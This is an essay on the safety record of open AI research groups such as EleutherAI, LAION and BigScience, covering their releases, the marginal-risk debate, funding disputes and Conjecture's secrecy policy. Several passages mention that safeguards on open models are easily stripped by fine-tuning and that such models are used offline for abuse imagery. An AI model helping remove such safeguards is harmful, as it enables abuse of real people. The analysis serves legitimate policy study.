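# The safety record of volunteer and open AI research groups

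## Who the open research groups are and what they released

Open research collectives organise AI research in public, largely through volunteers, and let outsiders join their projects. The best known are EleutherAI, LAION and BigScience, which started in 2020 and 2021. At that time, a few companies built nearly all large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict and produce more of it) and kept most of them private. The collectives trained their own models, assembled the training datasets, wrote software for studying the results, and gave most of it away. Many of the people involved, especially at EleutherAI, also worried about AI safety, the problem of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or their own behaviour. People in the field still disagree about whether the releases helped with that problem or made it worse.

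### EleutherAI's models

In mid-2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's servers and with its permission. EleutherAI began that July, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to build a public copy. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members on how the group worked, most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Leahy had free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme. In its history of that first year, EleutherAI says that nobody expected to get very far, but that they had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic.

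Copying GPT-3 meant pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text or images. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the task as p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), which means that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make real text more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. It takes far less computation than pretraining, so a group that publishes a pretrained model spares others most of the computation. In Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), Mehdi Cherti of LAION put pretraining at even a fairly small scale at 300,000 hours of processor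 time, or 34 years on a single chip.

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers compiled their own. They released the Pile, 800 gigabytes of varied text, on New Year's Day 2021. A day later EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would supply the processors for a GPT-3-sized model. In exchange, the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights, or parameters. Neither side paid the other. In March the group released two practice models, called GPT-Neo. These had sat on members' hard drives for months because the team didn't think anyone would care about models that small, but people did. GPT-J, released in June with 6 billion parameters, performed about as well as Curie, a mid-sized model that OpenAI offered to its customers.

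A global chip shortage delayed GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI released on 9 February 2022. With 20 billion parameters, it was the largest language model then free to download, though still a ninth of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3. Its next important release, in December 2022, was Pythia, a family of models with between 19 million and 13 billion parameters. Pythia was built for interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it gives. It comes with checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points during training, so that researchers can watch an ability or a bias develop. EleutherAI had also offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but reports that it received "zero serious requests".

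### Weights, data and code

"Open" can refer to a model's weights, data or code. Open weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Open data lets other people inspect what a model learned from or train a new model on it. Open code lets them repeat the training procedure. EleutherAI usually released all three together, which is rare. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define an open model by its weights alone, but note that some research needs more, such as access to the training data to work out whether a model has amplified a bias in it.

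A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them, or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down its own download page, but other people already have copies and can pass them on, and the developer can't see what they do with them. Restricting who may download the weights doesn't help much either. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and the weights leaked anyway. Developers therefore have to do most of their work against misuse before release, which is the starting point of *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

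### LAION, BigScience and smaller groups

LAION did for images roughly what the Pile had done for text. OpenAI had published the weights of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, but not the 400 million image-caption pairs it was trained on. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, and other enthusiasts he had met on Discord set out to make an open equivalent. Their software searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with captions and kept the pairs that scored well on CLIP. The volunteers released 400 million pairs in 2021 and then 5.85 billion, as LAION-5B. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) recommended the larger dataset for academic research only. In Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*, Schuhmann puts the budget at "maybe" $10,000. Emad Mostaque, who had paid for some of LAION's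 computing, founded Stability AI, which trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the collection.

BigScience was a temporary workshop. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, trace it to talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the public bodies behind Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. Over about eighteen months, more than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly to the project's releases. Participants split into 30 working groups, on topics from engineering to law, under an ethical charter they had drafted together. They produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face announced BLOOM on 12 July 2022. Its licence restricts some uses.

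Louis Castricato, an EleutherAI member, started CarperAI in spring 2022 to spread reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they prefer. CarperAI and its partners announced an open model with 70 billion parameters. EleutherAI's later account of CarperAI's work lists two code libraries, trlX and OpenELM, but no such model.

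The people who write interpretability tools barely form an organisation. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, which Bryce Meyer now maintains. It loads more than 50 open models and shows users the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce an output. *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) provides code for training sparse autoencoders, small extra networks meant to separate those activations into recognisable features. Bloom and Chanin describe many of their contributors as wanting to protect humanity from AI risks. Contributors and users meet on a shared Slack, and the work depends on models with published weights.

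| Date | Release | Group | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2021 | The Pile | EleutherAI | 800 GB text dataset |
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | Language models, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | Language model, 6 billion parameters |
| 2021 | LAION-400M | LAION | 400 million image-caption pairs |
| 9 February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Language model, 20 billion parameters |
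| 12 July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | Multilingual language model, 176 billion parameters |
| 2022 (paper in October) | LAION-5B | LAION | 5.85 billion image-caption pairs |
| 2022 | trlX | CarperAI | Code for training on human feedback |
| 2022 | TransformerLens | Nanda and contributors | Interpretability library |
| 16 December 2022 | Pythia | EleutherAI | Model family with training checkpoints |
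| 2024 | SAELens | Bloom, Chanin and contributors | Interpretability library |

### Unpaid work and the lull of 2022

EleutherAI worked in public more than the other groups did. It had no formal membership, and anyone could read nearly every channel and join in. A participant with an idea would usually try a first experiment alone, recruit volunteers if it looked promising, and then ask for time on the shared machines. Phang and colleagues, who were themselves part of EleutherAI, contrast this openness with LAION, which did much of its work on a second, private server, and with BigScience, which used an invitation-only Slack. However, Akiki and colleagues point out that anybody could read BigScience's working documents.

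The donated computing power included chips from Google and CoreWeave and time on public supercomputers in France and Germany. The labour was also unpaid, which proved to be the weak point. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who lost interest, delivered late or never delivered. Other laboratories could take ideas from the open channels and publish first. The group thought carefully about its major releases, but it could not screen everyday chat for infohazards (true information whose spread could cause harm) and relied on members' good sense.

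After GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI nearly stopped working. Its retrospective covers April to July 2022 in a chapter titled "Identity crisis" and attributes the slowdown to people leaving or turning to other projects. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, a company working on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend). Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, went to OpenAI. Stability AI hired most of the people with experience in image generation, while Stella Biderman and others put their time into BigScience. People wanted to be where the activity was, so each departure made the next more likely. This is the group's own account, but it is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe.

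Biderman spent that summer planning how to revive EleutherAI. Like Leahy before her, she had concluded that a group can't keep people if it teaches them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asks them to work for free. She started the Pythia project in an open channel, persuaded others to run projects on the server again, and helped core contributors find funding to work part-time. Stability AI supported the revival. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute, with Hugging Face, Stability AI, Canva and the investor Nat Friedman among its backers. In LBC Group's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*, Biderman said that paid staff could take on "longer and more involved projects than would be feasible as a volunteer group". Shivanshu Purohit, one of the institute's first leaders, explained to The NonProfit Times that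 non-profit status also let it accept company money.

Hobbyists built EleutherAI, which now has 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers. Its server is still public, but the group now asks people who come to learn about AI research mainly to watch. LAION, also a non-profit, lists a core team of 21 people and asks for donations of money, computing and storage.

### What would have happened anyway

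Any judgment of these releases depends on their marginal effect, the difference each made compared with what would have happened without it. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, no larger language model was free to download. By the end of that year, on EleutherAI's own count, it was tied with two others for sixth largest, and the largest open model was as big as GPT-3. Any help it gave safety researchers or spammers that they couldn't have got elsewhere therefore came mostly in the first months after its release.

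Kapoor and colleagues, including Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, turned this idea into a six-step procedure for assessing harms. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the harm, assesses how easily new defences could deal with any increase, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still be right, but they were not enough on their own to show that open models had raised the risk.

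In their own trial runs, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Such images were common before open image models, but the models made them much easier for amateurs to produce, and the developers' safeguards were easy to remove. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. This second verdict applies to the models of early 2024 and may not hold for later ones.

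Critics object to the choice of baseline. If every developer compares its new model with the open models already available, each increase in risk looks small and nobody is responsible for the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as the "boiling frog" scenario and calls for a fixed threshold of tolerable risk to be set first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects outright making an open release depend on a comparison with the previous one. Three developers were already in this position in August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, so each developer could truthfully say that its own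 model added little.

This objection counts against using marginal risk to decide on future releases. Marginal risk works better for judging past releases, because the historical question is what a given release changed, though that is harder to answer than it sounds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends the marginal-risk comparison and observes that most evaluations don't carry it out systematically.

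Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure has no way to weigh benefits against risks, covers only known kinds of misuse, and excludes scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, which many safety researchers care about most. The six steps also don't address whether a release speeds up AI development in general. The question of what a release adds beyond what was already available still applies to all of these, and to benefits as well. For example, a safety paper that used Pythia counts in EleutherAI's favour only to the extent that no other available model would have served the purpose.

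### Whose work is it?

EleutherAI says on its website that it has produced more than 200 papers, and it lists *BLOOM* and *LAION-400M* among them. EleutherAI members worked on BLOOM, but Hugging Face and French researchers started the project, and a French public grant provided the computing. *LAION-5B* has authors from LAION, EleutherAI, several universities and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, including Cherti and Jenia Jitsev, who co-founded LAION and work at Jülich. LAION avoids the question of which group owns such projects by saying that they belong to the people who build them.

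CarperAI's affiliation is even less clear. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* describes it as a lab of EleutherAI. Habib, of its partner Humanloop, called it "a Stability AI company" in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. When EleutherAI announced its new institute, it listed Castricato's team among three groups that had left to start their own organisations.

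How much credit a collective deserves for a piece of work depends on who started, led, did and paid for it, and on whether it would have happened without the collective. By this test, Pythia is clearly EleutherAI's own. OpenFold, an open reconstruction of a protein-structure model, is not, and EleutherAI itself describes its part there as minor. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Biderman alongside researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so EleutherAI can claim only a share of that paper. Research by outsiders who simply downloaded a model should be counted separately because the outsiders did the work, though the collective may have made it possible.

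## The case for releasing models openly

EleutherAI's main reason for releasing models was to make research by outsiders possible. By 2021 people had questioned the safety of its GPT-3 project many times, and EleutherAI answered them in a short post called *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The group was "quite certain" that building and releasing the model would do more good than harm. Its argument has five premises:

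1. Some important safety research needs the weights of large models.
2. Models of GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous, so there is time to study them before dangerous ones arrive.
3. More than 99% of the damage happened when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper and showed that such a model was possible.
4. Nobody can keep the technology from well-funded bad actors, and they cause most of the harm.
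5. Secrecy doesn't repair the weaknesses in public debate that language models might exploit.

If all five hold, a release makes new research possible and adds little risk, because the people most able to do harm would have had the technology anyway.

EleutherAI never meant its case for open release to cover every model. It would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Leahy repeated in a 2022 interview with the Open Source Initiative that the group had never favored making everything public. *GPT-NeoX-20B* by Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), the paper that accompanied the group's largest model, similarly warns that the case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances".

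### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, but GPT-3's customers saw only its outputs. Some abilities also appear only in large models. EleutherAI gave the example of few-shot learning, in which a model does a task better when its prompt includes a few worked examples. Leahy saw an "arbitrage opportunity" in paying to train a model once so that others could experiment cheaply.

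Black and colleagues couldn't afford to run their few-shot tests on GPT-3 and had to reuse other people's figures. Their results also show why researchers need to study more than one model. Earlier researchers, who had studied only GPT-3, found that worked examples did not raise its scores on a test of academic knowledge. But GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq family of models both improved substantially with five examples.

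Some of EleutherAI's research agenda did not require access to model weights, however. Black and colleagues also wanted to see whether models could write out their reasoning, act out characters with goals, or help with alignment research, and researchers can try much of that with a model hosted on a company's servers. They cited seven papers as proof that earlier releases had helped, but one dates from 2020, before EleutherAI had released any model, and another examines datasets.

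Nora Belrose of EleutherAI made a broader argument for access in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Before GPT-3, according to Belrose, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and their theories did very little good. Neural networks are also "white boxes", meaning that researchers with access can read and change every number in them. The standard training method, gradient descent, uses this access to calculate which small change to the parameters would most improve the model's performance, which nobody can do with a brain. But Belrose was arguing against a pause in AI research, and staff at a closed company have this access to their own models, so the argument supports building and studying strong models more than publishing them.

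Developers can also share a model's weights with researchers without releasing them to everyone. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of OPT-175B, its 2022 replication of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of how nine such models spread, estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the weights this way. But weights shared with researchers can leak, as LLaMA's did in 2023.

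### How long the models stay safe to study

EleutherAI argued that GPT-3 was not catastrophically dangerous, since it already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. That was a fair inference about takeover, but it had no bearing on fraud or harassment, and it applied only to models about as capable as GPT-3. The quadrillion-parameter limit left an enormous range of sizes with no rule. Size is also a poor measure of danger. Rethink Priorities judged that GLM-130B, a Chinese model from 2022, was probably better than GPT-3, despite having a quarter fewer parameters. EleutherAI later adopted a test that doesn't mention size, under which it would take on a project only if it believed the project would cause no net increase in existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable.

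A developer can also measure how dangerous a model is. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. That result is a much better argument for releasing gpt-oss than the absence of a catastrophe was for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, though it doesn't carry over to stronger models.

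According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, AI systems may already be superhuman at hacking, and the industry expects open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In October 2026, a run of critical software flaws came to light, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, took it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize". The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

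GPT-3's harmlessness is therefore not evidence about the open-weight models of 2026. Each model needs its own evidence, and there is now less time to gather it. Rethink Priorities counts 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and the release of an equally good open model. Astral Codex Ten gives a gap of six months, which is not measured in quite the same way but is much shorter.

### The 99% claim

EleutherAI did not define "damage" or show a calculation behind the 99%. The figure makes more sense as a claim about knowledge. OpenAI had shown that a fairly simple design improves greatly when made bigger, and anyone with enough money could then copy it. As the post puts it, "The only secret was that it was possible." EleutherAI listed six similar projects at other organisations and cited OpenAI's estimate that it was at best about six months ahead.

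Much of this argument holds up. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, and that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the models that followed. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but they had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 were. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have made the discovery about six months later, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months.

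The post was wrong to extend its argument from rich companies to everybody else. EleutherAI argued that if "random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model, just about anyone could, but the volunteers never managed it. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, the only known builders of comparable models were companies with more than $10 million in capital and their academic or state partners. Better chips and free software had made the work far cheaper by 2022, but OPT-175B still cost Meta about $6 million in computing, including failed attempts. Leahy himself said that year that perhaps a few hundred people had hands-on experience of building large models.

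Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back the paper on its own model for nine. It also estimates that both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

### People who could never have trained a model

EleutherAI assumed, without giving data, that the most dangerous 1% of actors are responsible for more than 99% of the harm. Leahy argued that if "a few hackers in a cave" can build these models, a government that wants to spread disinformation, such as Russia's, can buy a supercomputer and do the same. Black and colleagues added that the people who argue against release don't propose to stop using the models themselves, and that companies and governments are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* similarly describes terrorists with bioweapons as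 a real worry, but a state such as North Korea gaining the power to kill billions as a more central one.

All of this concerns actors who can afford to train a model. Most offenders can't, and the GPT-3 paper was no use to them, but they can use published weights, as criminals did with GPT-J. Rethink Priorities estimated that running BLOOM for a day, long enough to write 150 million words, would cost $240 in computing. The same output from GPT-3 would have cost $4,000 and gone through a company that could cut the customer off. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Hugging Face hosts about 7,000 models that people have fine-tuned to lack safeguards. He also reports that offenders prefer open models for making images of child sexual abuse, because the models run offline, where moderators can't see them.

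Black and colleagues expected their release to benefit mainly people with "less funding and infrastructure". That group includes petty criminals as well as graduate students, and a release is valuable to both because they lack resources.

EleutherAI could reply that these harms, though terrible for the victims, are small compared with what a state can do. That depends on how much a model lets one person do. GPT-J didn't give anyone the power of a state. If a later model came close, wealth would no longer indicate who is dangerous. Astral Codex Ten expects some warning first, since a model would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and the median attack by non-state groups has killed nobody. But the post concedes that the warning might never come, because such attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly.

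### "Photoshop for text"

The rest of EleutherAI's post is about disinformation. The group argued that troll farms and social media algorithms were already doing more harm than language models, and that a company that put its model behind a paid service was engaging in "security theatre" that cost it almost nothing. It called language models "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that Photoshop had not been banned. Leahy had argued in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything.

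The comparison with Photoshop had come up earlier, over GPT-2, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* treats it sceptically. One obvious difference is that a person has to make each fake picture, while a language model can produce text unattended. EleutherAI was right that hiding a model doesn't make the public better at spotting lies, but a delay can give people time to build defences.

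### Concentrated power

LAION's case is more political. On 29 March 2023, after a proposal to slow down AI research, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues published their *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*. They warned that universities, government agencies and nations were coming to depend on a few corporations with little public accountability. They argued that a slowdown would make this worse, because companies and states would carry on "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to check what they were doing. The petition called for a publicly funded laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, with at least 100,000 advanced processors and open-source models.

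LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* made a similar case against parts of the EU's draft AI Act, arguing that treating every general model as high-risk would entrench the large firms and leave Europe dependent on foreign ones. Neither document calls for unlimited openness. The petition proposes security levels for dangerous work, like those in biology laboratories, and the letter proposes testing the riskiest systems in a sandbox, a closed environment with strong security.

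Belrose worries that enforcing a worldwide pause would need a global authority, which might become a permanent tyranny. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, raises a similar concern about access, arguing that if only groups rich enough to train the best models or ruthless enough to steal them have access to them, those groups could become more powerful than any state.

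Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and open models as the only counterweight. Companies now make the case for open models too. Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out a month later, and OpenAI signed it.

Open weights reduce users' dependence on AI companies, since no company can take back a model that people have downloaded. But training the next model is still very expensive, so users rely on whichever companies choose to keep publishing. LAION wanted public computing power as well as open models, presumably because it didn't think releases were enough. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, shares the worry about power concentrating in a handful of companies but rejects "openness at all costs", and asks for a research commons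 with the resources to compete.

### Outside scrutiny

Stella Biderman told a US Senate forum that closed models are no safer than open ones and that their dangers are "just hidden". In her statement, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she argued that commercial safety filters are better at making models look safe than at making them safe, and that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their products' limits. Anyone can search the training data of EleutherAI's models to see whether an answer is new or copied. This check requires open data, however, and Biderman noted that even companies that publish their weights increasingly keep the details of training secret. Her argument therefore supports the release of Pythia much more strongly than the release of a model's weights alone.

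LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) compares open AI to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose many users find flaws and fix them promptly. Outsiders may well find flaws in open models just as quickly, but fixing them is harder. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but Leahy said in 2022 that nobody could yet repair a failure they had found in a model. Even if the developer trains a better version, anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it.

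### What the argument predicts

If the case for release is right, several things should be true of the years since 2021:

- Researchers outside the large companies used the released models for safety work that they could not have done through a company's servers or with someone else's weights. Some of their findings also apply to stronger models.
- People who downloaded the language models did little harm compared with well-funded actors who trained their own. Widespread, serious abuse by small offenders would count against EleutherAI even if no catastrophe followed.
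- The leading companies gained little from the releases, because they already had better models and knew that scaling worked. Black and colleagues made this prediction explicitly.
- Outsiders found problems in the open models and datasets that would have stayed hidden in closed ones, and somebody then fixed them.
- The groups held models back, or at least tested them harder, as capabilities grew. EleutherAI's quadrillion-parameter limit means little if nobody ever applied a limit in practice.
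- Universities and small firms became less dependent on a few companies.

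## The case for withholding, and the case for deciding release by release

Many people who worried about AI safety thought that EleutherAI should never have trained its models, let alone released them. They thought the open collectives mostly did capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whatever its effect on safety, and nobody can take back what the groups published. While Leahy ran EleutherAI, he thought that some models and discoveries should be public and others shouldn't, and that somebody had to judge each one. BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but attached conditions as a precaution.

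### Why withhold

A group can't take back a model once it is published, so waiting is valuable when nobody knows whether a release will do good. Suppose a release has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average. If the group waits a year, finds out which case it is in and publishes only in the good one, the average rises to 0.6 units, or 0.3 if the delay halves the benefit. This calculation assumes that during the year the group learns something and nobody else releases an equivalent model.

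Advocates of withholding also argue that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, so the builders will get more use out of any idea that both can read. Some conclude that alignment researchers should discuss new ideas about AI only in private, with people they trust. One forum commenter raised a similar objection with EleutherAI about its models, arguing that if researchers who care about safety can benefit from access, so can researchers who don't.

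Alignment research can itself make models more powerful, so good intentions don't remove the problem. Leahy has argued that a model better at doing what people want is almost always a stronger model. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method CarperAI set out to spread, makes a model follow instructions more reliably, which also makes it a better product.

The work already put into a model can also make it harder to withhold. By the time EleutherAI had a model to release, its volunteers had worked on it for months without pay, and one of the group's defenders asked who could have told them at that point not to publish. A critic replied that this is generally how people end up creating catastrophic risks. If the critic is right, a group needs to decide before training starts whether it will release the model.

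The argument for withholding is strongest when a developer is ahead of everyone else, as OpenAI and DeepMind were when they delayed their papers. EleutherAI was copying a kind of model that several companies could already build, so withholding GPT-J would mainly have kept it from people who couldn't train their own.

A rule against publishing anything that might do harm would rule out most safety research too. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work, has written that hardly any project meant to improve the long-term future has more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing so.

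### A refusal and a grant

The charge that its work advanced AI capabilities cost EleutherAI funding at least once. Leahy applied on the group's behalf to the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned him down. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, described the decision in an email to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on 2 April 2023, which he reproduces in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from the same year. According to the email, the fund told Leahy that EleutherAI's work "mostly seemed like capabilities-research", but that it would be "pretty interested" in funding alignment research by some of the same people.

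Habryka was in a position to know, since he helped Bergal, Zhang and colleagues write the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The refusal was also not unusual, since according to that report the fund turned down half of the applications that it didn't reject at first glance.

Habryka adds that Leahy then told people that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had refused EleutherAI because it didn't want to support "pre-paradigmatic" alignment research, meaning research in a field that hasn't settled on its basic methods. Habryka says that Leahy had both the funder and the reason wrong, and that Open Philanthropy had never evaluated a grant to EleutherAI. Some of the confusion may be innocent, because Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. This is Habryka's side of the story, from an email he wrote to warn Yudkowsky about Conjecture.

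Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant to EleutherAI of $2,642,273 over four years (Biderman put it at three) for Nora Belrose to study interpretability and hire other researchers. Biderman remembered the process as very easy. She and Belrose spent about half an hour explaining their research and another half-hour on their plans, and by then the funder's staff were enthusiastic.

The two decisions are consistent. The fund had considered supporting EleutherAI as a whole, and the group was best known for training language models. Open Philanthropy paid for one researcher's programme, which was the sort of work the fund had told Leahy it might support. By then EleutherAI also employed staff and had produced several interpretability papers.

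So the grant doesn't mean that anyone had come to approve of the model releases. But it does leave people who like the research and dislike the releases with an awkward question about which models interpretability researchers outside the big companies should have used instead.

### What EleutherAI held back

In another 2022 interview, Leahy defended his claim that EleutherAI had never meant to release everything. He said the group had made at least two discoveries about how to get more out of language models before anyone else, and had kept them secret. One, he said, was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. This often improves answers to hard problems without further training. He said EleutherAI later published the idea, but he did not identify the other discovery.

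There is very little evidence for this beyond Leahy's word. He believed he had shown an early draft to Yudkowsky, who might be able to confirm it. That offers a way to check the claim, but it isn't corroboration. Even if Yudkowsky remembered the draft, that wouldn't show that EleutherAI was first. EleutherAI's paper on GPT-NeoX-20B lists written-out reasoning among the things the group wanted to study, but it came out after Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. A dated draft or a private chat log would be much better evidence. The group's public channels probably wouldn't help, since members would have kept a secret out of them.

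People who already distrust Leahy will want that evidence. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an attack on Conjecture, accuses him of overstating his accomplishments in 2019 and of changing his position on releasing language models. But the claim is plausible. Finding the technique takes only a capable model and some experimenting with prompts, and EleutherAI's members had access to GPT-3's outputs and to models of their own. This also limits what secrecy could achieve, because anyone else with access to GPT-3 could find the technique, and others soon did.

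Leahy also said that EleutherAI would not release a model that was better than the state of the art or larger than any before it, a rule that outsiders can check. All its language models followed the rule, but only in comparison with the private models of large companies, since GPT-NeoX-20B set a record among downloadable ones. The rule also has the same weakness as the marginal-risk comparison, because it sets no fixed limit and a group that follows it may release bigger models as the companies build bigger ones.

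A group that judges each release separately can admit to a mistake more easily than one that believes in openness as a principle, because it doesn't have to give up its whole philosophy. Leahy, for example, said that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake. He didn't think it was, because interpretability researchers had made good use of it, but he said that people who disagreed weren't being unreasonable.

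The weakness of deciding release by release is that a group that withholds a model can't stop people it has trained from releasing one elsewhere. EleutherAI was so decentralised that people working under its name pursued quite different projects, and Leahy acknowledged that a public community has trouble containing anything. He also said that several other open groups, some of which had split off from EleutherAI, wanted to release everything, and that he strongly disagreed with them.

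### Conjecture's default of secrecy

At Conjecture, Leahy reversed the default, so the company keeps its research and models private unless it decides to publish them. He compared this to wearing a seat belt. He expected to publish much of the company's work, and perhaps nearly all of its interpretability research, but he wanted time to think first. Conjecture planned to consult outside alignment researchers before releasing any model.

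Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out the procedure. It applies only to information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Facts that would merely embarrass the company don't count. Every project is secret, private or public:

- Staff may discuss a secret project only with the individuals on its access list, and should not reveal even what it is about.
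- They may share a private project with members of approved groups.
- They may talk about a public project with anyone, within reason.

Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy, the company's "infohazard coordinator", must give reasons if he refuses. Opening a project up is harder, because every member of the project and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Making a private project public requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of the company's trusted outside advisers. Anyone who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job, including executives.

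Conjecture keeps secrets even from its own staff because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If n people each keep a secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is pⁿ. For 30 people, that chance is 74% when p is 99%, 21% when p is 95%, and 4% when p is 90%.

Leahy also wanted to protect people who ask for caution. He had heard that safety researchers at DeepMind wanted to withhold its 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which showed how to train better models with the same amount of computation, and that colleagues who wanted to publish it had pushed back hard. This account is hearsay, but it is plausible that people who object to publishing lose goodwill in a laboratory where everyone publishes. Leahy said that people at Conjecture should lose "zero social capital" for keeping something secret.

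Readers of the policy spotted several problems. One noted that it is mostly a procedure that, apart from five examples of presumed infohazards, leaves the project leader and the coordinator to work out what is dangerous. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, since each of them gets a veto. A third worried that a busy coordinator would hold up research for months.

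A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check any of it, whereas EleutherAI's mistakes were public. Staff must admit, if asked, that they are keeping secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether those secrets are dangerous, useful to other safety researchers or uninteresting.

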